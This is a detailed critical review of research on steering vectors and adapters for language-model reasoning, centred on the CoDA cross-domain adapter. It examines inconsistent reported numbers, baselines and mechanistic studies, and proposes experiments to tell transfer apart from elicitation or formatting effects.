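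The effect of CoDA on Gemma-3-4B can depend heavily on the target task. CoDA raises the model's score on LogicalDeduction by about 12 points but lowers its score on ProofWriter from 62.7% to 57.5% with LogicalDeduction as the source, and to 58.0% with FOLIO. These are the only two cases of negative transfer among the 64, and the drops are too large to be due to chance. DIN scores about as low on ProofWriter, at 56.0% and 57.5%, while learned CoT Vectors slightly improve on zero-shot. Liu and colleagues found that examples from another domain often harm small models, and suggest that surface differences interfere with such models' reasoning. This can't fully explain the drops with CoDA, which puts no examples in the prompt.

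### Model size

CoDA's gain over zero-shot accuracy shrinks as the four Qwen models get larger, from 8.1 points to 6.0, 4.4 and 4.0. Yan and colleagues write that the method's effectiveness "consistently scales as the model size increases". CoDA's accuracy does rise with size, but the unmodified models' accuracy rises more. From Qwen2.5-14B to 32B, zero-shot accuracy rises by 3.0 points and CoDA's by 2.6.

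Smaller gains in larger models don't necessarily mean that the adapter works less well in them, because larger models make fewer mistakes that it could correct. CoDA removes a nearly constant share of the error across the Qwen models, 16% in the smallest (8.1 of 50.1 points) and about 17% in the others.

The Gemma models follow a different pattern, with gains of 6.4, 7.7 and 7.8 points from smallest to largest. The printed zero-shot averages are too high for the two larger models, and correcting them raises those models' gains to 8.4 and 9.1 points. Most of this comes from LogicalDeduction, where the larger Gemma models score between 73% and 78% unmodified, while Qwen2.5-32B already scores 83%. Two model families are too few to say how the benefit depends on size.

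### Why LoRA scored so badly

LoRA lowers average accuracy in seven of the eight models, by as much as 9.6 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the source domain and to "mode collapse", in which the model's outputs shrink to a few patterns. Overfitting is a reasonable suspicion, since Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Chain of Thought Reasoning for Smaller Models*, describe memorisation as a common problem when small models learn from worked solutions.

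LoRA's losses depend almost entirely on the target task, but overfitting should make them depend on the source. In the six models of up to 14 billion parameters, LoRA loses an average of 15.5 points on ProofWriter, 9.9 on FOLIO and only 2.4 on LogicalDeduction. The loss on ProofWriter is similar whether the training task was LogicalDeduction (16.5 points) or FOLIO (14.5). After training on grade-school arithmetic, LoRA loses just 3 points on LogicalDeduction, where a model that had merely memorised its source should also do badly.

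Differences in answer format don't explain the poor transfer well either. A model trained to end its solutions with a number might fail to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, but LoRA also transfers badly between tasks that share a format. Training on CommonsenseQA with LoRA lowers the LogicalDeduction score by 4.3 points, more than training on GSM8K does, even though CommonsenseQA and LogicalDeduction are both multiple choice. LoRA also transfers badly in both directions between FOLIO and ProofWriter, which both ask for a verdict on a conclusion.

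The format of the target questions might still play a part. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used test sets of the same sizes as CoDA's, and its ProofWriter sample has equal numbers of statements that are proved, disproved and unknown. But the ProofWriter prompt that Liu and colleagues print tells the model to answer A or B. If CoDA's experiments combined such a sample with such a prompt, a model that always followed the instruction could score at most 66.7%. Higher scores, such as Gemma-3-27B's 77.3% without any intervention, would require the model to ignore the instruction. Fine-tuning might then lower accuracy simply by making the model give one of the two listed letters more often. But FOLIO's prompt lists all three options, so this can't explain the loss there.

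The training setup seems a more likely cause of LoRA's losses than memorisation. Among the Qwen models, the loss grows from 4.7 points at 3B to 9.6 at 14B, then drops to 1.9 at 32B. Among the Gemma models, the two smaller sizes lose 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the largest gains 0.8. Such an abrupt recovery would be surprising if memorisation faded gradually with size, but different settings for the larger models would easily explain it. Yan and colleagues list two LoRA ranks, 8 and 16, but don't say which models used which or how many passes LoRA made over the data. They also never test LoRA on its own source domain. If a model trained on FOLIO did worse on FOLIO than before, the problem would be in the training or the scoring, not in transfer.

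The comparison is weak evidence on whether steering transfers better than fine-tuning. A usable LoRA baseline would need a stopping point chosen on held-out source questions and a count of the answers the scoring program could not read.

### Conflicting numbers

Several results appear in the CoDA paper with two different values.

| Quantity | Main results table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
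| CoDA on Qwen2.5-14B | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Learned CoT Vectors on Gemma-3-27B | 81.9% | 27.7% |
| CoDA on Gemma-3-12B | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| CoDA on Gemma-3-27B | 85.0% | 82.9% |
| LoRA on Gemma-3-12B | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| LoRA on Gemma-3-27B | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| CoDA's largest gain over zero-shot | 14.6 points | 12.3 points |

The discrepancy for Qwen2.5-14B changes the ranking because 77.0% is below DIN's 77.5%. It comes from the two pairings that transfer to ProofWriter, for which the loss ablation table lists 66.1% and 67.1% instead of 70.1% and 72.1%. The lower figures would also add two cases of negative transfer, since the unmodified model scores 67.7%.

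Other parts of the table are too regular. For five of the eight models, all 40 of DIN's scores are multiples of half a point, although the other methods' scores are not. As in the ablation, some of these scores, such as 85.5% on LogicalDeduction, are impossible for a single run. For these five models, CoDA also beats DIN by 0.5 to 2.0 points in all 40 comparisons. For the other three, the difference ranges from −2.1 to +6.1 points, as one would expect from sampling error of one to two points plus some real variation.

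The gap between P-tuning and LoRA is also nearly constant, even though the two methods train different parts of the model. P-tuning scores 1.7 to 2.2 points higher in all 64 cases. Learned CoT Vectors score 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than CAA in all 64.

The results with GSM8K and CommonsenseQA as sources are the most troubling, because only these pairings start outside logic. For Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, CoDA's accuracy on LogicalDeduction is exactly 1.0 point higher with GSM8K as the source than with ProofWriter, and exactly 1.0 point lower with CommonsenseQA. The same pattern appears in 21 of the 27 method-and-model combinations, including these three. BM25 with Gemma-3-4B scores 41.3% with examples from ProofWriter and supposedly 42.3% with examples from GSM8K. Liu and colleagues also report 41.3% for ProofWriter, but 62.7% for GSM8K. The number of examples might explain part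 of the 20-point gap between the two GSM8K scores.

Even the zero-shot scores on FOLIO vary with the source in the pairing, although the unmodified model doesn't use the source. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table lists 68.5% in one column and 70.2% in the other. If these are two runs of the same test, repeating a run can change the score by more than CoDA's average lead over DIN on that model.

Copying mistakes, rounding and filling in scores from neighbouring cells would all produce these patterns, so we can't tell how the numbers came about. But the table can't be a plain record of separate measurements, so the sampling errors calculated above are a best case. The gains over zero-shot come from the same table, but they are more credible than the rankings because they are larger than the differences that determine the rankings.

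Releasing the models' answers would settle most of these questions. The DIN paper and Liu and colleagues' study link to code, but the CoDA paper does not. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or follow-up.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Accuracy on these datasets depends only on the final answer. The CoDA and DIN papers both illustrate their success with the same FOLIO puzzle, about a school club member called Bonnie, but the reasoning is flawed in both cases.

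In CoDA's version, one premise is that people who chaperone school dances are not students, and another is that all young children and teenagers who wish to further their academic careers are students. The question is whether Bonnie chaperones dances if she wishes to further her academic career. The two premises are compatible and together imply that a teenager with academic ambitions doesn't chaperone dances, but Yan and colleagues credit CoDA with finding the "deductive conflict" between them. The puzzle as printed doesn't include Bonnie's age, so the question can't be answered from the premises.

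In the DIN paper's version, members of the club either perform in talent shows or are inactive, and all inactive members chaperone dances. It follows that Bonnie performs in talent shows, chaperones dances, or does both. With DIN's example in its prompt, the model labels this false because it treats two rules that apply in different circumstances as a contradiction. Yan and colleagues nevertheless present its final answer as a correction of the unmodified model's error.

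Two examples are too few to tell how common this is, but they mean that a gain of a few points on questions with three possible verdicts could come from better guesses as well as better deductions. Grading the written steps, or checking them with a theorem prover as Pan and colleagues' system does with its translated problems, would distinguish the two.

### Untested domains and models

CoDA's three targets are established logic benchmarks with plenty of worked solutions, unlike the fields the method is meant for. Researchers could still run a realistic test by taking a specialised field where experts have already written answers, withholding those answers during training and using them only for scoring.

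Results from retrieval suggest that LogicalDeduction may be an unusually favourable target. For Gemma-3-27B, the average gain on LogicalDeduction calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores is 9.4 points, over four sources and three retrieval methods. On AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from law school admission tests, the same methods gained an average of only 0.8 points, even though the baseline of about 40% left far more room for improvement. Mathematics looks no more promising. In the DIN paper, examples from logic datasets raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of only 0.2 points, though most models already scored above 90%. CoDA might do better on either kind of target, but nobody has reported testing it.

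The choice of models also limits how far the results apply today. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025, and none of the eight is a current reasoning model trained to write long solutions. An adapter may improve newer models less. In the DIN paper, an unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 81.7% on FOLIO, higher than the 79.1% that CoDA reached with a model more than three times its size. The two papers used different FOLIO test sets, but the DIN paper's seems harder, since the older models tested in both papers all scored lower on it, by up to 14 points.

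Yan and colleagues also leave out an alternative that needs no source domain. CoDA requires a pool of target questions, and one could have a model solve each of these several times, keep the solutions whose answers agree, and use them as examples or to train the adapter. If that worked as well as CoDA, there would be little reason to transfer anything from another domain.

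## What the intervention changes in the model's computation

Suppose a steered model solves a logic puzzle that it got wrong before. The intervention may have given the model a way of reasoning that it lacked, which is what Yan and colleagues mean by transfer. It may instead have led the model to work through a puzzle it could already solve, which researchers call elicitation. Or the model's earlier answer may have been right but in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Accuracy rises by the same amount in all three cases. Yan and colleagues don't examine what their adapter does to the computation, so most of the evidence comes from fixed steering vectors, which are easier to analyze.

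### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of a frozen model, which they added to every token's hidden state. The model writes several solutions to each problem, those with the correct final answer earn a reward, and training adjusts the vectors to make rewarded solutions more likely. The training data doesn't need to include worked solutions. The table compares training these vectors with training all the model's weights by reinforcement learning. Each score is the average of eight attempts at 500 problems.

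| Model (% correct) | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, full fine-tuning | MATH, before | MATH, vectors from GSM8K | MATH, vectors from MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

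On GSM8K, the vectors achieve 88% to 100% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Vectors trained on GSM8K also achieve at least 87% of the gain on MATH from vectors trained on MATH. This is far stronger evidence of transfer between datasets than the 0.7-point gain that Wu and colleagues found for CoT Vectors, although GSM8K and MATH both contain mathematics problems.

Two of the models start with scores near 1%, which probably understates their arithmetic ability. Both are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The reward counts only answers inside a particular LaTeX command that draws a box, so a correct answer in plain text scores zero. Learning to write the box would raise the score even if the reasoning stayed the same. Sinii and colleagues don't report how many of the original answers were correct but unboxed.

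Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows instructions and still gains 21 points on GSM8K. But Wu and colleagues measured 77.4% on GSM8K for the same model without a vector, so a different prompt or sampling method might provide about half of that gain.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills, but their argument assumes that a vector can only amplify features a network already contains, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The small size of the vectors is a better argument. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers in total, which are the same for every problem. It's implausible that training so few numbers could give a model arithmetic skills it lacked.

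### A gain from the opening word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, much of the same team (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) studied how such vectors work. They trained a single vector in one layer per run, covering every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The unmodified Qwen model averaged 14.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and full fine-tuning raised this to 43.8%. A vector in the last layer alone raised it to 29.4%, about half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

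No layers remain to process that vector, so it goes straight to the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. There it raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, changing each token's score by roughly the same amount on every problem. The vector can't improve any calculation inside a forward pass, so all 15 points must come from the model writing different tokens.

The vector promotes the token "To" most, mainly at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues left out the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Many worked solutions begin with a phrase like "To find the total", so the word probably leads the model to write one. In Llama, the last-layer vector promotes "Step" but provides only 3.0 of the 14.7 points that full fine-tuning gains. When the model always picked its most probable token,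 adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing later tokens.

Another part of the gains arises because reinforcement learning makes good solutions more probable, so random sampling produces fewer errors. In these tests, the models choose each token at random according to its probability. If the unmodified Qwen model always picks the most probable token instead, its accuracy rises from 14.3% to 24.8%, an increase equal to 37% of the gain from steering all layers. For Llama, the same change raises accuracy from 11.7% to 21.5%, or 70% of the gain.

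### From the penultimate layer to the middle

Qwen scored 36.9% with a vector added in its second-to-last layer, which leaves only one layer to process the vector. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points within that last layer. Over half of the gain remained when they added it just before the feed-forward part (MLP), bypassing attention. Adding it only to the value vectors of one attention head recovered the full gain.

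That head doesn't need to move any information between tokens for this to work. If its attention weights on the earlier tokens are $a_j$, their values are $v_j$, and the steering vector $s$ adds $Ws$ to every value, then

$$\sum_j a_j (v_j + Ws) = \sum_j a_j v_j + Ws$$

because attention weights always sum to 1. The head adds the same constant at every token, whichever tokens it attends to. So one could get the same effect by adding a slightly different vector after attention, and a vector trained in that position did reach 38.8%. Besides "To", the penultimate vector promotes words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as line breaks and the symbol that starts a comment in Python. In Llama, about 70% of the gain survives without attention, and no single head accounts for the rest.

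The layers where steering works best are the least understood. Single vectors did best in layers 14 and 16 of Qwen, at about 40%, and in layer 9 of Llama, at 24.7%. CoDA's adapter is also in the middle of the network. The vectors from all of Qwen's layers except the last produce similar average shifts at the top of the network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. This suggests that they end up favouring similar tokens, but it doesn't show what they change in the layers in between.

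Accuracy also drops sharply, to about 21%, for vectors in layers 23 and 24 of Qwen. The cause is a normalisation step at the entrance to layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step does as well as vectors in the surrounding layers outside the dip. An equally ordinary cause may explain why accuracy with Wu and colleagues' CoT Vectors varied so much from layer to layer in the same model.

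### Longer answers from a single push

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. On 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they looked for features that respond differently when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning than when it asks for a direct answer. They then boosted a chosen feature only while the model generated the first token of its answer.

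When the prompt asked for a direct answer, intervening only on the first token of the response raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, and the average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead gave 79.3% with 234 tokens. The unmodified model generated everything after the first token, so the intervention elicits reasoning the model can already do. It also adds computation, because the model does the arithmetic in the extra tokens.

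He and colleagues found the feature using arithmetic, but it also helped with logic. On a version of LogicalDeduction with three objects, Llama's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.6%. Gemma-3-12B's rose from 86.4% to 95.6%, and its average answer grew from 4 tokens to 36. CoDA also gained most when LogicalDeduction was the target, with nearly any source. A push towards longer answers would explain both the gain and why the source mattered so little, but only if the models answered too briefly without CoDA. Yan and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

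On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, boosting the feature lengthened Llama's answers from 2 tokens to 43 but left accuracy unchanged at about 28%; writing out steps helps only if the model can carry them out.

### Swapping vectors between related models

If steering vectors encode a reasoning skill, they might also work in a closely related model. Sinii and colleagues swapped vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of each model, which have the same number of layers and the same width. They measured the resulting gain as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. This share ranges from 0.94, for vectors moved from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, to −0.34, for vectors moved from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

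The negative result is less dramatic than it looks. The receiving model gains only 3.1 points from its own vectors and loses 1.0 point with another model's vectors. The small gain from its own vectors is more informative than the ratio of the two changes. Vectors raise the base Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 36.4%, close to the instruction-tuned version's starting score of 35.8%, so instruction tuning has already done most of what the vectors do for the base model.

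One of the high shares depends on the prompt. Vectors from the base Llama-3.1-8B raised the score of its instruction-tuned version from 3.3% to 17.0%, a share of 0.74. That test used a prompt template the instruction-tuned model handles badly. With the template from the main experiments, the model scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with them. Either the vectors mainly offset the harm done by the first template, or they work only with the template used to train them, and neither would count as a transferable reasoning skill.

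### A teacher's vector in a smaller model

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection*, tried to transfer reasoning from a large model to a small one. They learned a CoT Vector in the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and trained a matrix to convert the vector's 3,584 numbers into the 1,536 that fit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model whose weights stayed frozen. They trained the matrix on 200 problems that had final answers but no worked solutions. In a second experiment, on the programming test HumanEval, they tried to transfer reasoning from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

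| Vector added to the small model (% correct) | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.08 | 72.81 |
| Trained directly in the small model | 37.46 | 71.93 |
| Random vector of the same length, converted by a trained matrix | 42.63 | 70.18 |
| Teacher's CoT Vector, converted by a trained matrix | 59.13 | 77.19 |

The HumanEval gain, from 83 to 88 correct programs out of 114, could easily be luck, but the 21-point MATH gain is certainly real. LoRA reached 48.98% with the same 200 problems, although it also trained on the worked solutions. Qi and colleagues take the two controls as evidence that the teacher's vector is valuable.

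The mathematics of the method makes that doubtful. The teacher's vector $v$ is the same for every problem, so the small model only ever receives one vector, $z = Pv$, where $P$ is the trained matrix. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix and the vector as follows:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, g v^\top \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad z \leftarrow z - \eta \lVert v \rVert^2 g$$

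This is ordinary training of $z$ with a different learning rate. The direction of $v$ affects only the starting point, $P_0v$, which is a random vector if the matrix starts random. With Adam, the usual optimiser for such training, the learning rate is multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries instead of by $\lVert v \rVert^2$. Both controls and the main method therefore search the same set of vectors and differ only in where they start and how fast they move.

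If each of the 3,584 numbers in $v$ has size 0.1, Adam's multiplier is about 358, so a directly trained vector with the same nominal learning rate would move 358 times more slowly. It would barely change in two passes over 200 problems, which fits the control's score of 37.46%, almost the same as with no vector. Qi and colleagues don't give the learning rates, the matrix's starting values or the variation between repeated runs. Without a tuned learning rate for the direct vector, the experiment doesn't show that any reasoning passed from teacher to student.

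One fixed vector can greatly improve a base model, but the instruction-tuned version of the same small model, which already scored 76.10% on MATH, gained only 0.34 points. Its vector changed 183 of 4,800 answers from wrong to right and 167 from right to wrong. The net gain of 16 answers is smaller than its standard error, which is about 19 for 350 changed outcomes.

Sample answers suggest why the base model had so much to gain. When asked the price of some erasers and pencils, it repeated one meaningless token 502 times until it reached the length limit. With the vector, it solved the problem. On another question it repeated a different token 460 times, and the vector changed nothing. In a third case the vector corrected an algebra mistake. Qi and colleagues picked these examples by hand and don't report how common each kind of failure is, so we can't tell how much of the 21-point gain comes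 from stopping this repetition.

The vectors also raised scores on SVAMP and ASDiv, two collections of short arithmetic problems that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. On SVAMP, the base model's score rose from 26.2% to 70.1% with the GSM8K vector and to 62.3% with the MATH vector. On ASDiv, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and 69.4%, respectively. These gains are large, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. A model that solves 45% of GSM8K should do better than 26% on SVAMP, whose problems are mostly simpler. Again, the most likely limit on the base model's scores is the form of its output.

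Qi and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength using a support set of 200 labelled problems from the official test set, which they excluded from the final scores. This still requires target answers, but it avoids choosing and scoring on the same problems. That separation matters because the instruction-tuned model's chosen setting on GSM8K gained 5.0 points on the support set but lost 0.1 on the remaining problems.

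### A base model with a reasoning model as guide

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked what a base model would need to match a "thinking model", which is the same model after further training to reason at length. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates every token while the thinking model processes the same text.

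When the base model and the thinking model would write the same next token, the hybrid adds no steering vector. When their next tokens differ, a small sparse autoencoder classifies the thinking model's hidden state into one of 5 to 15 categories of reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result. The hybrid then adds a steering vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, with a strength set by a small network.

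Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems. In the four pairs whose thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed 76% of the accuracy gap on average, though it steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%.

The hybrid did much worse with distilled models, which learn by imitating solutions from a stronger model. The paper gives an average recovery of 11% for these four pairs, but that appears to cover only two of the three benchmarks. The printed scores for all three give an average recovery of 8.5%. With vectors and guidance from a distilled model, the same Qwen2.5-32B reached only 78.4% on GSM8K. This counts against a pure format explanation, because any decent set of vectors should fix a format problem in the same base model.

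Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. Their ablations on two of the pairs support the claim about reinforcement learning. The full hybrid recovers about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduces this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length makes the model perform worse than it does without steering. When the hybrid steers at random positions, the smaller model loses accuracy and the larger one recovers 28%.

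The second half is less well supported. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could reflect a failure to find good vectors. The title also overstates what the base model can do unaided, because a trained thinking model has to run beside it to identify where it is about to go wrong. A simple control would be to have the base model output its second choice wherever the two models disagree, without any vectors. If that recovered most of the gap, knowing where to intervene would matter much more than knowing which kind of reasoning to apply.

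### Resa's portable adapters

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) describe reasoning ability as an adapter that can be trained on one model and plugged into another. Their adapters are LoRA weights spread across the whole network, whereas CoDA uses a single module to correct hidden states. They first train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's hidden states as a model reads questions and answers. They then insert the autoencoder into a model, so that its reconstructions replace the original states, and train LoRA weights to minimize the resulting change in output. Finally, they remove the autoencoder and keep the LoRA weights.

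R1-Distill-1.5B, a small distilled reasoning model, averages 41.2% on six benchmarks without an adapter. It averages 47.9% with an adapter trained on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 47.5% with one trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 47.3% with one trained on R1-Distill itself.

These weights seem unlikely to carry any reasoning, because the training objective never rewards a correct answer and R1-Distill has had far more training in reasoning than the Qwen models the adapters came from. Wang and colleagues also counted the "reasoning features" at each layer, which respond only to the tokens that mark the start and end of the model's thinking. Across the 26 layers they tried, the correlation between the number of these features and the resulting score is about −0.2, and the layer with the best score has none.

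The scores vary across layers with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The sampling error of a single average is over 2 points, mainly because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the differences between layers may be due to chance. All 26 adapters beat the unadapted model, which suggests that the procedure helps. Repeating it with an autoencoder trained on unrelated text would show whether the improvement has anything to do with reasoning.

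### From fixed vectors to a large adapter

Not all of these findings apply to CoDA's adapter for Gemma-3-27B, which has 14.5 million trained parameters. The less impressive explanations for the gains still apply, because an adapter can learn to add nearly the same vector to every state. It can therefore promote an opening word, lengthen an answer or repair its format, as a fixed vector can. If we take Yan and colleagues' averages at face value, learned fixed vectors provide 40% to 92% of CoDA's gain over zero-shot, depending on the model.

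The adapter has 14.5 million parameters, so unlike an intervention of a few thousand numbers, it can hold a lot of new knowledge. It may be large enough to memorise the teacher states for all of FOLIO's training questions, but it adds too little computation to carry out a long deduction itself.

The result that steering bypasses attention doesn't apply to adapters either, because it depended on adding the same vector at every token. An adapter adds a different correction to each token it changes, so what an attention head passes on depends on where the head is attending. The adapter could also change the attention weights, and with them the flow of information between tokens.

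The best evidence on what an input-dependent correction adds comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained steering vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. One fixed vector per steered layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. Vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. There, Cai and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with

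$$\delta(h) = B\,\sigma(Ah)$$

which has the same form as the two-layer network that CoDA probably uses. With a single hidden unit, only the strength of the correction varies between tokens. Even this improved accuracy in all four of the high layers they tried. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement, so the benefit comes from reacting to the token and not from having more parameters. With 16 hidden units, the correction came close to retraining the layer fully.

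In those high layers, the single unit's output was mostly near 0 or 1, so it acted like a switch. In lower and middle layers, its output varied more smoothly. When a fixed vector is added in the middle of the network, the many layers above it can make its effect depend on the context. CoDA's adapter is also in the middle, which weakens the case for using a large nonlinear network there.

The kind of teacher could matter more than the layer. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors did much worse with teachers not trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes collapsed when the teacher's outputs differed too much from the student's. When the difference was large, full fine-tuning did best, then LoRA, then vectors. They infer that a larger difference requires corrections that depend more on the input. The hybrid's poor results with distilled models fit this pattern.

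CoDA's teacher states come from solutions in a dataset, which may be quite unlike anything the model would write. That makes CoDA more like distillation than reinforcement learning. This is a reason to prefer an adapter to a fixed vector, and not to assume that the success of vectors trained by reinforcement learning will carry over to CoDA.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The format explanation is the easiest to check. Someone could rescore the saved answers with a method that accepts any clearly stated conclusion, then count how many answers the original scoring program couldn't parse, with and without the adapter.

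A more interesting experiment would extend the "To" test by having the steered model write the first sentence and the unmodified model finish the solution. If the unmodified model keeps most of the gain, the adapter works by getting a solution started. One could also give both models the same half-finished solution and compare how they continue. If the steered model does better, the adapter helps with the reasoning steps.

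One could measure how much of the gain comes from writing more text by requiring both models to answer immediately. Any gain that remains can't come from longer text. When the models are allowed to write out their reasoning, accuracy should be compared at equal answer lengths.

If the adapter elicits an existing ability, the unmodified model can already solve, at least occasionally, the problems that it gets right with the adapter. Researchers could test this by sampling the unmodified model many times on those problems. They would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer, because a model that guesses at random among FOLIO's three verdicts has a 98% chance of hitting the right one within ten attempts. If many samples contained no sound solution, that would be evidence of a new ability, though not proof.

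An invented rule would test more cleanly whether the adapter can teach the model something new. The source solutions could use a made-up logical connective whose meaning appears nowhere else, and the target questions could require it. Eliciting what the model already knew would not help it answer them, because it would not have seen the definition before.

Finally, one could pair each question with the solution to a different question and train CoDA's adapter on the resulting teacher states. If target accuracy rose as much as it does with the correct solutions, the adapter would not be learning how to solve particular problems.

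## When steering carries over to new inputs

Yan and colleagues tested CoDA on only three logic benchmarks, and their results are too inconsistent to show how well steering transfers. Researchers have tested other methods on other kinds of new input, such as harder problems, another subject, another language or a reworded prompt. The methods also need different labels, which matters when the target domain has none.

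### Confidence as a substitute for answers

Kang, Shi and Chen (2026), in *Model Whisper*, use no labels at all. They put 20 trainable vectors in front of the question, where the embeddings of 20 extra tokens would go, and keep the model frozen. These Test-Time Steering Vectors are part of the input. The method adds nothing to the hidden states at a chosen layer, but attention can read from the vectors in every layer. For one prepended vector $p$, and ignoring token positions, the output of the first attention layer at token $i$ changes from $t_i$ to

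$$t'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i W_V p$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to $p$, and $W_V$ is the matrix that computes value vectors. A worked solution in the prompt produces the same kind of mixture. Because $\alpha_i$ differs between tokens, even a fixed input vector affects some tokens more than others.

The training signal is entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are:

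$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ that could come at position $t$. The model writes solutions to unlabelled test questions, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to lower the average entropy of the tokens the model writes. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.33 if one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, whether or not the more likely token is correct.

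| Model (% correct, before → after) | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 → 74.4 | 12.9 → 22.8 | 16.7 → 29.8 | 42.5 → 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6 → 49.4 | 17.3 → 17.6 | 11.6 → 14.2 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

The vectors in this table were trained on the same questions used to score them, but without the answers. Kang and colleagues also tested vectors on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Vectors trained on MATH500 raised Qwen's accuracy on AMC23 to 62.5%, almost as high as the 65.0% from AMC23's own vectors. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so this is a gain of eight problems. On Minerva Math, the MATH500 vectors scored 26.5%, compared with 22.8% for vectors trained on Minerva itself. That difference is about ten problems out of 272 and could be luck, but the gain over the original 12.9% is too large to be luck.

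Low entropy can stand in for correctness when a model's most frequent answer is usually its best one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and its other attempts give many different wrong answers. If it always gave its most frequent answer, its success rate would rise to 100%. But if half of its attempts gave the same wrong answer, doing so would lower its success rate to 0%. Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the answer. For example, a model stuck repeating a phrase assigns a very high probability to the next token.

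Kang and colleagues acknowledge that minimising entropy can make a model certain but wrong, and argue that freezing the weights protects against this. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, accuracy rose as entropy fell, then levelled off. This result covers only one model and one dataset, and a domain where the model has a systematic misconception would be a harder test.

Some of the gain may come from less random output, which by itself raised the same model's accuracy considerably in Sinii and colleagues' tests. Kang and colleagues don't give a sampling temperature, so it is unclear how much their vectors add beyond this effect.

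Most of what the vectors learn seems to apply to many questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training one set of vectors on all of MATH500 raised accuracy by 29.0 points, while training separate vectors for each question raised it by only 4.0. This fits the evidence that steering often gets a base model to write out a solution at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already writes out solutions, and it gained almost nothing.

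Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, appears to be an exception, rising from 51.8% to 60.2% on MATH500. But the starting score is suspiciously low, since *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.0% for the same model and benchmark. Kang and colleagues stop generation after 3,072 tokens, which could explain the low score by cutting off long reasoning, but then the model should also have failed on the much harder AIME24, where they report 56.7%.

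### Neurons linked to correct reasoning

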